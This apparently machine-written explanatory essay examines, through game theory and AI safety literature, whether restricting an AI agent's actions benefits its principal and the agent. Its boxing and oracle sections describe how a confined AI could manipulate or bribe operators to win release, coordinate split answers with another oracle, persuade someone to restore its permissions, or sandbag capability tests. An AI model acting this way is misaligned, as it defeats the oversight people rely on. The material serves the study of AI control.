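# Whether restricting an AI agent's action space can improve its outcomes and safety

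## What it means to restrict an agent's actions

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues goals by taking actions, such as running code, sending email, searching the web or spending money, with little step-by-step supervision. Its *action space* is the set of actions it can take, given its abilities, tools and permissions. A coding agent that can write to only one folder has a smaller action space than the same agent with an administrator's password. People who run agents routinely restrict this set, mostly to prevent accidents. The question of whether such restrictions make anyone better off is older than AI. Employers face much the same question with employees who know the job better than they do and want slightly different things from it.

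An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic intends its Claude models to behave, uses the word for the parties whose instructions count with the model. It distinguishes them from third parties, whose interests matter but who don't give the model instructions. One agent can have several principals, such as Anthropic, the business that builds a product on the model, and the person using the product. Most of the theory simplifies this by assuming a single principal, although the business that sets an agent's permissions is often not the party that bears the consequences.

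*Restriction* means removing actions from the action space. A penalty leaves an action possible but lowers the agent's reward for taking it. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) model both as rewards that a designer attaches to actions. A prohibited action carries a reward of minus infinity, so removing an action is the limiting case of penalizing it. Outside the model, a penalty deters only an agent whose objective takes it into account, while withholding a password stops every agent that needs the password. Telling an agent to leave a database alone is also not a restriction, because the agent can still delete the database if it disobeys.

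### Four ways to make the set smaller

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal et al.), a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, describes a hypothetical user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. At least four restrictions could have prevented the purchase, and they fail in different ways.

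The simplest way to restrict an agent's actions is to withhold or limit a permission or a tool. An assistant with no payment card cannot buy a plane ticket, and one whose card is capped at fifty dollars cannot buy a ticket that costs more. Shavit and colleagues suggest keeping agents away from weapons, and having them "time out" at intervals until a human reviews and reauthorises them. Limits like these are exact and easy to impose, but they cover only what somebody thought of beforehand, and an agent that is allowed to send email can get around them by persuading a person to take the forbidden action for it. An agent's action space includes whatever it can bring about through other people, so a list of its tools can badly understate what it can do.

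Isolating the environment targets those indirect routes. The agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment whose few connections to the outside pass through monitored channels. The cheesecake assistant might fill a basket in a copy of the shop and never reach the airline's site. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* distinguishes this local environment from the broader world, where better international coordination might limit the damage after an AI escapes. It also distinguishes oversight, like prison guards who notice and respond, from other hardening, like the static bars on a cell.

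A developer can also withhold the capability itself, by leaving some knowledge out of the training data or by "unlearning", which means editing the knowledge out of a trained model. Because this restriction is part of the model, it still holds if the sandbox fails. But it rules out legitimate uses too, since an assistant that knows nothing about booking flights can't help a customer who wants to book one. It is also hard to verify that the knowledge is missing, because a model may deliberately underperform when tested on the skill. Carlsmith adds that a superintelligence cannot lack the cognitive skills that worry people, because by definition it is vastly better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

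The last way is to require approval. The agent can still take the action, but only if a person agrees each time, so the principal makes the final choice in the cases that matter most. In the cheesecake example, a request to confirm the flight to Tokyo would probably have prevented the mistake. But how much approval helps depends on how carefully the user reviews each request, and a user who approves everything leaves the action space as large as it was before. Shavit and colleagues point out that the user needs enough context to understand what they are approving, and that a user who faces many requests must decide each one quickly.

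### What "better off" means for an AI

A principal is better off when it gets more of what it wants. An AI is better off in a narrower sense, when the outcome scores higher by the AI's own objective. This does not imply that the AI has feelings or interests. Bergemann and colleagues describe one reading of "AI preferences" as just shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable enough, an observer can describe them as though the system were maximising some function, whatever is going on inside.

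*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) examined how stable the preferences of 20 language models from ten providers are. Each model chose between two tasks and then started on the one it chose. The study looked only at dispositions to choose, not at consciousness or pleasure, and found some regularities. Models picked the shorter version of a job more often when the job was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. More capable models also fell into fewer cycles, in which a model picks the first task over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first.

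Preference cycles matter for the argument below because an agent choosing among options in a cycle has no best option, and then "higher by its own objective" means nothing. So the vocabulary fits capable models better than weak ones. It is still an idealisation, because consistently preferring some kinds of task is very different from having a single objective that governs everything an agent does. The scores used below simplify the agent's actual preferences.

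### Why a lone agent gains nothing from a smaller menu

Take an agent that acts alone, and suppose it always picks the action with the highest score by its own objective. Call its full set of actions $S$, the smaller set left after a restriction $T$, and the score of an action $u(a)$. Then

$$\max_{a \in T} u(a) \;\le\; \max_{a \in S} u(a) \qquad \text{whenever } T \subseteq S.$$

The proof is that every action in the restricted set was also in the original set, so the agent could already have chosen it. The score stays the same if the agent's best action is still available, and drops if its only best action is removed. This also holds under uncertainty if $u$ is the expected score given what the agent knows, and for long tasks if each "action" is a complete plan.

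Part of this also holds when there are other players. Bowling and Veloso (2004), in *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, treat the lone agent as the simplest case of a game with any number of players. They note that restriction can never benefit the restricted player in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, or in a team game, where everyone receives the same payoff. The team result assumes that the players find their best joint plan, which real teams sometimes fail to do. In one of their experiments, a learning program had to play "paper" half the time in rock-paper-scissors. Its opponent was not told about the restriction but learned to exploit it, and won a sixth of a point per round on average. Two unrestricted players would break even.

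The inequality also gives a first reason to take *instrumental convergence* seriously, the thesis that agents with very different goals find the same means useful, such as resources and open options. If an agent acts alone and chooses perfectly, an extra option never lowers its score and may raise it, whatever its goal. It is harder to determine how far this gives a restricted agent a reason to regain its options, and the answer depends on a formal theory of power.

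The result assumes that outcomes are judged by the agent's own objective, that nobody else reacts to which actions the agent has available, and that the agent always chooses the best available action. If any of these assumptions fails, restricting the agent's actions can help somebody.

### When the agent and the principal want different things

Suppose training has left the cheesecake assistant with an objective that rates outcomes by how authentic the ingredients are. Its three possible actions are to order from a local shop (A), to buy the plane ticket (B), and to only write a shopping list (C).

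| Action | Value to the principal | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| A: order locally | 5 | 4 |
| B: buy the plane ticket | −10 | 6 |
| C: write a list | 2 | 1 |

With the full menu, the agent picks B and the principal gets −10. If B is removed, the agent's best remaining action is A. The principal gains 15 points, but the agent loses 2, as the inequality requires, so this is not a *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves at least one party better off and none worse off. If A is also removed, the agent chooses C, and the principal's payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the agent's from 4 to 1. Both are now worse off than they were with A, so restoring it would be a Pareto improvement.

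If the principal removes A but overlooks B, the agent still buys the ticket. The menus {A, C} and {B, C} are the same size, but the principal's results under them differ by 15 points. The number of actions a restriction removes is therefore a poor measure of how much it improves safety.

A penalty for choosing B could have the same effect as removing it, but only if the penalty is large enough. With a 1-point penalty, the agent still prefers B, which scores 5 against 4 for A. A 3-point penalty lowers B's score to 3, so the agent switches to A. The principal has to know the agent's scores to set the penalty, but it can remove B knowing only that B is bad for the principal, as long as it has thought of B.

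Economists call the general version the delegation problem. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), which traces it to a paper by the economist Bengt Holmström, gives it in this form:

$$\max_{D \subseteq Y} \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[u_P(y^*(\theta), \theta)\big], \qquad y^*(\theta) \in \operatorname{Arg}\max_{y \in D} u_A(y, \theta).$$

Here $Y$ is the set of all actions and $D$ is the part of it that the principal permits. The agent observes the circumstances $\theta$, which the principal does not, and picks the permitted action $y^*$ that is best by its own score $u_A$. The principal, who can neither pay nor fine the agent, chooses $D$ in advance so that the agent's picks do as well as possible on average by the principal's score $u_P$. If the principal knew $\theta$, it could permit only the best action. Because it does not, any action it removes may be the right one in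 some circumstances. The *bias*, meaning the distance between the action the agent prefers and the one the principal prefers, largely determines how much freedom the principal should leave the agent.

### When somebody else reacts to the menu

If the principal in the table can also leave the agent switched off, which is worth 0 to both sides, a principal who expects B will leave it off. This result is an *equilibrium*, a combination of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The principal would get −10 by switching the agent on, and the agent can change nothing while it is off. A promise to order locally would not help, because the agent would score higher by breaking it once switched on. If B is removed and the principal can see that, the principal switches the agent on and the agent orders locally. This time the restriction is a Pareto improvement, since the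 principal goes from 0 to 5 and the agent from 0 to 4.

Giving up options in a way that others can see and nobody can undo is called *commitment*, and game theorists have studied it at length. How often a player gains from commitment depends on the game. The simulation *How often does taking away options help* generated small two-player games with random payoffs and deleted one option from one player. The player who lost the option usually came out ahead in fewer than a third of the games, while the other player gained in about half. Random payoffs don't resemble any particular real situation, so these figures only suggest that the effect is not a rare exception.

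### When the agent chooses badly

Restricting an agent's actions can improve its results by giving it fewer chances to make mistakes. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), a test of language models in a large collection of software tools, several models completed fewer tasks as the researchers added irrelevant tools. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) isolates the cause more cleanly by keeping each question fixed and varying only whether a related but unnecessary tool was available. The models gave 1,056 answers without the tool that they did not give when it was available.

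This argument for restriction is weaker than it looks, at least for strong models. In *InData* (2025), a test of data analysis with 100 tools, the small model xLAM-1B went from 11.1% to 42.8% on easy questions when it received only the tools each question required. Large models did better with all 100. *InData* also took the required tools from a solution that had already been verified, which isn't available for a new problem. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope raised the answer rate by as much as 45.6 percentage points without removing the tool, but it also reduced tool use in some cases where the tool was needed.

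So better models weaken the case for restricting an agent to protect it from its own confusion, but strengthen the case for restricting it when objectives differ. This is because a skilled agent will find the plane ticket that a clumsy one might overlook.

There are four views on these cases. Game theorists hold that an agent and its principal can both gain when the agent visibly loses an option. Advocates of confinement would isolate an AI, or build it only to answer questions or present choices to people, because they think a small action space protects people even when nobody knows the AI's goals. Critics of confinement reply that a capable enough agent will find actions its designers didn't think to block. Others would design the remaining options so that the agent scores well by cooperating and has less to gain from a forbidden action.

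These camps disagree about whether a restricted agent has reason to regain the actions it lost. They also disagree about how tightly to restrict an agent whose aims are unknown, since any action removed may be the one the principal needed. And they interpret the evidence from working systems differently, because restrictions there have prevented both some harm and some useful work.

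## The view that fewer options can benefit both sides

The game-theoretic case for restriction grew out of the study of bargaining, where a party can gain by making some of its own options worse. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a buyer who wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house he values at $20,000. The buyer can't just say so, because the seller knows he would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. If the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, then a price of $17,000 would cost him $22,000 in total, and he would walk away. A seller who knows about the bet can only take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

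Removing those options altogether works too. Schelling's buyer might be an agent whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A company that sends an AI agent to haggle could do the same by setting a *cap* on the price the agent may pay, provided the seller can see the cap and believes that nobody will raise it. Schelling also described trucks with signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock, and a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a grade after recording it. Losing these options protects the driver and the instructor, since nobody gains by threatening a person who cannot comply.

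The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then saw it repeatedly in his work as a foreign-aid negotiator. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson quotes the game theorists Harsanyi and Selten, who credited Schelling with being the first to point out the importance of being able to make firm commitments.

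But Schelling limited the essay to what he called the distributional side of bargaining, where more for one party means less for the other. He explains how a restriction can help the party under it. Both parties can gain only in a different kind of game.

### Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and Braess's paradox

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

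| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| First driver goes straight | 4, 1 | −8, −8 |

The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other doesn't. In the third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10 and has an expected payoff of 2.8 points. If the first driver pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window in plain view, he can only go straight, so the second driver does best to swerve. The first driver then gets 4 points and the second gets 1. Compared with the third equilibrium, the first driver gains 1.2 points and the second loses 1.8, so the restriction helps the restricted player mostly at the other's expense.

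Throwing out the steering wheel also tempts the second driver to do the same, and if both do it, they crash. *The Commitment Races problem*, an online essay about advanced AI, generalises this worry to agents that care only about consequences, which have a reason to commit before others do, and therefore before they have thought carefully. In its hypothetical example, two AIs each modify themselves to punish bullies, but they define bullying slightly differently, and when they meet years later they are locked into a war. Schelling had described a milder version, in which two bargainers commit by letter and each signs before the other's letter arrives.

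A player can benefit from lacking an ability if the other player then has to act. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) describes two players who each decide whether to factor a large number. A player who factors it gets 1 point, and a player who leaves it to the other gets 3, but if neither factors it, both lose 10. If one player's computer is too weak for the job, the other has to do it, and the first player gets 3. With a better computer, the first player might get only 1, so he has a reason to turn down a free upgrade.

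In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can gain from losing an option, provided they both lose it. *Changing the Game* (Eshaghi Gordji, Abounoori and Berahman, 2026) uses a version in which two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4, and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 1. If a designer removes the option to defect for both players, each gets 3. Removing it for only one player would lower that player's payoff from 1 to 0 and raise the other's from 1 to 4.

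Braess's paradox extends this to a crowd. Suppose 4,000 drivers make the same trip every morning and can choose between two routes. Each route has a narrow road, which takes as many minutes as the number of cars on it divided by 100, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. One route starts with its narrow road and the other ends with its narrow road. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes

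$$\frac{2000}{100} + 45 = 65 \text{ minutes.}$$

Then the city builds a link, so fast that it takes no time at all, from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the other one. While the others still split evenly, a driver who uses the link and both narrow roads gets through in about 40 minutes. So drivers switch, and once everyone has switched, the trip takes

$$\frac{4000}{100} + \frac{4000}{100} = 80 \text{ minutes.}$$

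Closing the link would save every driver 15 minutes, but no driver would gain by avoiding it alone, because a crowded narrow road takes 40 minutes and a wide one takes 45.

### The deployment game

The case that matters most for AI has two players who move one after the other. A principal decides whether to deploy an AI. If deployed, the AI either complies with the principal's wishes or exploits its access for its own ends.

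| Outcome | Principal | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Not deployed | 0 | 0 |
| Deployed, AI complies | 3 | 2 |
| Deployed, AI exploits | −5 | 4 |

As with the cheesecake assistant, a principal who expects the AI to exploit its access doesn't deploy it, and both sides get 0. If the AI can't exploit its access, the principal deploys it, and the payoffs rise to 3 and 2. Economists find that both sides gain in a similar way when a principal limits an agent's discretion instead of refusing to delegate.

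The restriction benefits the AI only because it affects the principal's decision. Once deployed, the AI would score 2 points more if it regained the option.

An imperfect restriction can still benefit both sides. Suppose it fails with probability $q$, and the AI exploits if it fails and complies otherwise. The principal's expected payoff is $3(1-q) - 5q = 3 - 8q$, which is positive as long as $q$ is below 3/8. The AI's expected payoff is $2 + 2q$, so it does best under a restriction that is only just good enough to get it deployed. Both sides prefer some restriction to none, but they disagree about how tight it should be.

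The principal learns nothing from an AI's promise to comply, because an AI that intended to exploit its access would make the same promise. It would get 4 if the principal believed it and would lose nothing otherwise. Schelling advises the house buyer to make a claim true in order to be believed, because it is easier to prove something true than something false. Removing the AI's option to exploit makes its promise true. A contract that penalized the AI by more than 2 points for exploiting would do the same, if someone could enforce it against an AI.

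The restriction would be unnecessary if the principal knew that the AI would comply even when it could exploit. The principal would then deploy the AI with its full action space, and the payoffs would again be 3 and 2. But suppose the AI cannot show that it is trustworthy. If the principal thinks the AI is trustworthy with probability $p$, and expects any other AI to exploit, then the principal deploys only if $3p - 5(1-p)$ is positive, which requires $p$ to be above 5/8. At even odds, the principal doesn't deploy, so even a trustworthy AI gets 0. Removing the option to exploit would raise that AI's payoff to 2, and the AI would lose nothing because it was never going to use the option.

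The principal can find out by running a copy of the AI and watching what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) models a player who can give up some payoff to learn the other player's move before choosing its own. The deployment game is a trust game, and if the payoff given up is small enough, trust games with simulation have an equilibrium that is better for both players than any equilibrium without it. With the payoffs above and 0.1 given up per simulation, the principal simulates half the time and the AI exploits 2% of the time, for average payoffs of 2.84 to the principal and 2 to the AI. The AI still exploits occasionally because a principal who was sure the AI would not exploit would stop simulating, and the AI would then do better by exploiting.

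This depends on the copy behaving like the original. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) examines players who can randomise in a way the simulation can't predict, so checking reveals only the probability of each action. In the deployment game, the AI would then choose to exploit with a probability just below 3/8. The principal would still deploy it but would gain almost nothing, and checking would not be worthwhile. Checking can again benefit both players if the principal can choose intermediate levels of trust and full trust gives the AI a high enough payoff. For an AI agent, an intermediate level of trust could mean deployment with fewer permissions, so a smaller action space can make checking useful as well as replace it.

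### How often removing an option helps

These games were all chosen to make a point, so they don't show how common such effects are. The simulation of random games gives a rough idea. In it, losing an option usually helped the player who lost it less than a third of the time and the other player about half the time. The simulation drew every payoff at random between 0 and 1 and computed the equilibria before and after deleting the option. If a game had several equilibria, it averaged each player's payoff over all of them. A deletion counted as helping a player if that average rose at all.

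The player who lost the option gained most often when both players had many options, for example six each, and seldom gained when only he had many. The other player gained most often when he had many options himself.

These numbers are limited evidence for several reasons. The simulation counts improvements without measuring their size, and it weights every equilibrium equally, though real players may reach some more often than others. How often the restricted player gained is only an upper bound on how often both players gained from the same deletion. The simulation also didn't look for a useful option to delete, as a designer would. In the deployment game, deleting exploitation helps both sides, while deleting compliance leaves them at 0. A designer who understood the game would always delete exploitation, so the simulated frequencies understate how often such a designer's restrictions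 would help.

A designer who can remove only a few options may do worse by removing any. Pei (2016), in *When does restricting your opponent's freedom hurt you?*, gives an example in which a player who can delete a limited number of the opponent's actions does strictly better by deleting none.

Bowling and Veloso don't prove their claim that restriction never benefits the restricted player when payoffs are zero-sum or identical, but the zero-sum case takes one line. In a zero-sum equilibrium, a player gets the best payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. Write $\Delta(S)$ for all the ways of randomising over the full set of actions $S$, $\Delta(T)$ for those that use only the smaller set $T$, and $y$ for the opponent's strategy. Then

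$$\max_{x \in \Delta(T)} \min_{y} u(x,y) \;\le\; \max_{x \in \Delta(S)} \min_{y} u(x,y),$$

because every strategy on the left is also available on the right. Seeman proves a related result from the other direction: starting from a two-player game with a constant total payoff, raising one player's payoffs never leaves that player worse off in equilibrium. The loss from a restriction can be large. In another of Bowling and Veloso's experiments, a player with four regiments fought a player with three over two battlefields. When the stronger player could place only two of its regiments freely and the other two landed at random, its average lead of 14/9 points per round fell to zero.

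If an AI's objective were the exact opposite of its principal's, restriction could protect the principal but could never benefit the AI. Both can gain in the deployment game because their combined payoff varies: it is 0 without deployment, 5 with compliance and −1 with exploitation.

The claim about identical payoffs needs qualifying, because players with the same interests can still get stuck in a worse outcome. In an example from Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues, where interests almost coincide, two players get 3 each if both use an old technology and 5 each if both switch to a new one, but a player who switches alone gets 1. If both start with the old technology, a subsidy of less than 2 points for the new one gives neither player a reason to move first. Deleting the old technology moves both at once. Eshaghi Gordji and colleagues conclude that deletion can succeed where prices fail, but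 their argument depends on the assumption that players stay in the old equilibrium for as long as it remains an equilibrium. That assumption is plausible for railways but less so for software agents that can switch overnight.

### A governing body that only restricts

A city that closes the extra road in Braess's paradox doesn't need to pay drivers or know where they are going. Oesterle (2024), in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems*, builds a general method on this idea. A governing body watches a group of self-interested agents and adjusts which actions they may take. It hands out no rewards and needs no access to the agents' inner workings. Oesterle argues that governing by reward requires an unlimited budget and a way to compare what a reward is worth to different agents. Giving agents special abilities for cooperating works only if somebody can change how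 they make decisions and they want to cooperate. In his experiments, restricting the agents raised their total payoff well above what they reached without restrictions.

*Socially Optimal Non-Discriminatory Restrictions for Continuous-Action Games*, an earlier paper by Oesterle and Sharon, works out a simple version in which the governing body must impose the same restriction on every player. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because the governing body could dictate the result by leaving each player a single action. The paper recasts Braess's paradox as a two-player game with three actions, *a*, *b* and *c*. Action *b* is each player's best choice whatever the other does, so both choose it and get 1 each. If the governing body forbids *b*, the players get 2 each when one picks *a* and the other picks *c*, and 0 each when they pick the same action. Oesterle and Sharon count this as an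 improvement from 1 to 2, which is right if the players manage to pick different actions. If each tosses a coin, they average 1, the same as before.

Their other example is a market with two firms. The price is 120 minus the total quantity the firms produce, and each unit costs 12 to make. Without a restriction, each firm produces 36 units and earns 1,296. If the governing body caps production at 27 units per firm, each produces 27 and earns 1,458. But the buyers don't count as players in this game, and the cap raises the price they pay from 48 to 66. By the standard measure of buyers' gains from a market, they lose 1,134, while the firms together gain only 324. A restriction can therefore be a Pareto improvement for everyone in the model and still be a bad idea because of the harm to people outside it.

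To find good restrictions, Oesterle and Sharon start from the full action space and compute the equilibrium with the lowest total payoff. A restriction that still allows every action in that equilibrium also preserves the equilibrium, so it can't improve the worst case. Their algorithm therefore removes a small interval around one of those actions, computes the new worst equilibrium, and repeats this along every branch until nothing is left to remove. It then returns the best restriction it found. This assumes that every restricted game has an equilibrium and that the governing body can compute the worst one, which would require it to know the players' payoffs. The algorithm also maximises the total payoff, so some players may end up worse off, and Oesterle and Sharon acknowledge that not everyone gains in general.

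### Gains without predicting the equilibrium

Most of these arguments compare one predicted outcome with another, and the prediction may be wrong. Bowling and Veloso use the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose differently, both get 0. Forcing the first player to choose Bach leads the second to choose it too, so the payoffs are 2 and 1. This helps both players if they would otherwise have randomised and averaged 2/3 each, but it hurts the second if both would otherwise have chosen Stravinsky.

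In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer look for changes that don't depend on such predictions. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to a game that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before, given some mild assumptions about how players behave. In their main example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. Each country's parliament lets an expert commission decide whether to demand the desert or let the other side have it, and whether to raise an army. Having an army is always better than not having one, so both commissions will raise one, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war. Neither parliament has any idea how likely a war is.

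The parliaments can still improve on it. Each forbids its commission to raise an army, on condition that the other does the same. Each also tells its commission to treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were as bad as a war. The commissions now face a game with the same structure as before, so they should make the same demands. If only one side demands the desert, that side still gets it. If both demand it, they have a diplomatic quarrel instead of a war.

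The ban on armies would not be enough without the second instruction. The commissions would have less to fear from a clash and might make bolder demands, so a country that would otherwise have won the desert could lose it. This safe improvement therefore combines a smaller action space with a changed objective. It also assumes that the commissions never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. These assumptions are mild, but a commission that reacted to the word "army" rather than to the payoffs would violate the second.

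Sometimes one side can do this alone. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two owners each deploy a robot, and the robots share a resource that the second robot manages. The first robot's owner prefers that it steal from the resource no matter what the second robot does, so the second robot guards the resource closely, which slows both robots down. If the first owner commits the robot not to steal, the second robot no longer needs to guard the resource. The restricted robot's own side benefits, as the AI does in the deployment game.

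Part of a later paper, *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025), examines restricting a player's actions without changing its objective. The paper calls a commitment not to take certain actions *disarmament*. Others can check this commitment by watching what the player does, whereas checking that an agent is pursuing a new objective requires looking inside it. Disarmament is safe under either of two conditions. The first is that every outcome that could still occur is at least as good for everyone as every outcome that could have occurred before, and better than at least one of them. The second is that the new game has the same structure as the old one, with payoffs that are never lower and sometimes higher.

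Deleting defection from the prisoner's dilemma for both players meets the first condition, because both are then certain to get 3 instead of 1. Deleting exploitation from the deployment game also meets it, if the AI is sure to exploit whenever it can. Throwing out the steering wheel in chicken fails, because the second driver might have been about to get 4. The restriction in the two-player version of Braess's paradox also fails, because the players might pick the same action and get 0. With 4,000 drivers, closing the link is still technically unsafe, because everyone might take the same route and spend 85 minutes on it. But a roughly even split is so much more likely that no traffic planner would worry about this. Many worthwhile restrictions therefore don't meet this strict standard of safety.

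Safe disarmaments are also hard to find. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every game as games grow. This is true even when there are two players and only one gives up options. In a follow-up, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player and counted how often several kinds of safe improvement existed. The most successful method allowed players to pay each other and had them settle the matter through a symbolic game whose result they had committed to carry out. The experiment didn't include disarmament, so it remains unknown how often a restriction alone would produce a safe gain.

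### When both sides can expect to gain

A restriction helps only if the other party can see it. Schelling called it a needless surrender of flexibility to make a commitment that the other side can't see or understand. A principal that restricts its own AI knows what it tried to remove but may not know whether the removal worked, and in the deployment game it needs to be confident that the chance it failed is below 3/8. Outsiders who deal with the AI, such as the seller in a negotiation, know even less, and they have reason to be suspicious, because a player can gain by seeming more limited than it is. Seeman argues that people sometimes act less capable than they are for this reason, so evidence of a restriction is worth little if it is easy to fake.

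The restriction also has to last. Schelling noticed that the seller can find the third party to the house buyer's bet and offer a small sum to cancel it. The buyer could guard against this by betting with many people, or with someone hard to reach. In the deployment game, whoever can restore the AI's permissions is like that third party. The AI would gain 2 points from having exploitation restored, so it has a reason to persuade that person. A principal who expects the persuasion to work will refuse to deploy the AI.

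Finally, the AI gains only when its principal would refuse an unrestricted AI but accept a restricted one. A principal who would never deploy the AI leaves it with 0, whatever options it gives up. A careless principal would have deployed it anyway, so the restriction makes the principal better off but lowers the AI's score from 4 to 2.

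## The view that AI should be confined or built only to answer

In the deployment game, the principal knows what the AI would gain by exploiting its access. Advocates of confinement assume that nobody knows this about a powerful AI. Training shapes an AI's objective only indirectly, and testing may not reveal a harmful one, because the AI could do better by behaving well until it had the means to act. Without knowing the objective, the principal can't set a penalty of the right size, but removing an action prevents the AI from taking it, whatever its objective is.

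This argument has a simple formal version. Let $v(a)$ be the value of action $a$ to the principal. A principal who knows nothing about the agent's objective has to allow for any permitted action, so it can count only on the worst of them. If $T$ is what remains of the full set $S$ after a restriction, then

$$\min_{a \in T} v(a) \;\ge\; \min_{a \in S} v(a).$$

In the cheesecake example, removing the plane ticket from the menu raises the worst outcome from −10 to 2, the value of a shopping list. The principal therefore gets at least 2 from any assistant, even one trying to do harm.

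The principal needs to know what each permitted action can lead to. Advocates think this is easier to find out than an AI's objective, and for a shopping list it is. This is much harder for a system that writes free text, because "write an answer" covers every text the system could produce, and some might lead a reader to do something disastrous.

### Boxes and oracles

*Boxing* means isolating an AI in a sandbox. An *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions, usually from inside a box. The best-known early analysis is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

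A boxed oracle has no internet connection, bank account or robot body, and it can't copy itself to another machine. It can still choose the words its operators read. *An AI-in-a-box success model*, an online essay defending the approach, proposes running the oracle on hardware with no network connection, in an enclosure that blocks radio signals, since a program might find a way to transmit through the computer's circuits. The operators would often replace the oracle with a fresh copy of the trained model so that it couldn't build up a picture of the person questioning it. They would also tell it as little as possible about themselves and keep its answers short, because short answers leave less room for persuasion.

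Even a perfectly confined AI can influence people through its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) model an oracle that picks one output from a list. They assume that at least one output would eventually get the oracle released, perhaps by tricking or bribing an operator, and that release brings the highest possible reward. An oracle that can predict its readers well enough will then choose that output. Nobody knows whether such an output exists for any real system, although people playing the AI in informal experiments have often persuaded the other person to release them. Armstrong and O'Rourke make this worst-case assumption because a design that is safe under it should also be safe in easier cases.

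Their *low-bandwidth oracle* deals with the problem by limiting the possible answers. The operators list answers they are confident are harmless, and the oracle can only pick one of them, not compose its own text. In the extreme case, it gets a single question and can say only yes or no. For more general questions, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

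Suppose the approved answers are the names of companies, and the question is whose shares will do best next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke would give the oracle a reward of

$$R = \frac{n - r}{n - 1},$$

where $n$ is the number of companies and $r$ is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. The oracle gets 1 for naming the best company and 0 for naming the worst.

Answers that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the operators trust any five-bit message, which allows 32 different answers, but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but nobody has approved the resulting ten-bit message. If the operators can check the answer only when they have both halves, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both of them released. A single oracle could do the same over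 several questions if its objective covered all of them. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the oracle's reward to depend only on the current question, and want the operators to settle each reward before they ask the next question.

This requirement makes the design depend on the AI's objective, even though it was supposed to work without anyone knowing that objective. The list protects people from an oracle with any objective when they ask a single question, but over a series of questions it protects them only if the oracle considers just the current one.

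The answer to the company question could also affect the outcome. If investors read it and buy the shares, the named company may do best because the oracle named it. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider such questions the worst to ask a low-bandwidth oracle, because it would determine the outcome rather than predict it.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong's other design, the *counterfactual oracle*, allows long answers and removes the reward for influencing anyone. The operators ask about something measurable, such as a company's profit next year, and the oracle produces an answer that no one can see yet. A random draw then decides what happens next.

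With a small probability, say 1%, the operators never see the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an *erasure*. After an erasure, an automatic system waits until the company reports its profit, measures how close the answer was, and rewards the oracle accordingly. In the other 99% of cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the operators switch it off before they read the answer.

A manipulative answer earns the oracle nothing in either case. When people read the answer, the reward is already fixed at zero, and when the oracle can earn a reward, there is no reader to manipulate. Write $F$ for the true profit, $o$ for the oracle's answer and $E$ for an erasure. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

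$$-P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big[(F-o)^2 \mid E\big],$$

which is highest when $o = \mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$. This is the profit that the oracle expects if nobody ever reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by drawing the causes of the reward as a diagram. The actual state of the world has no effect on the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to change it.

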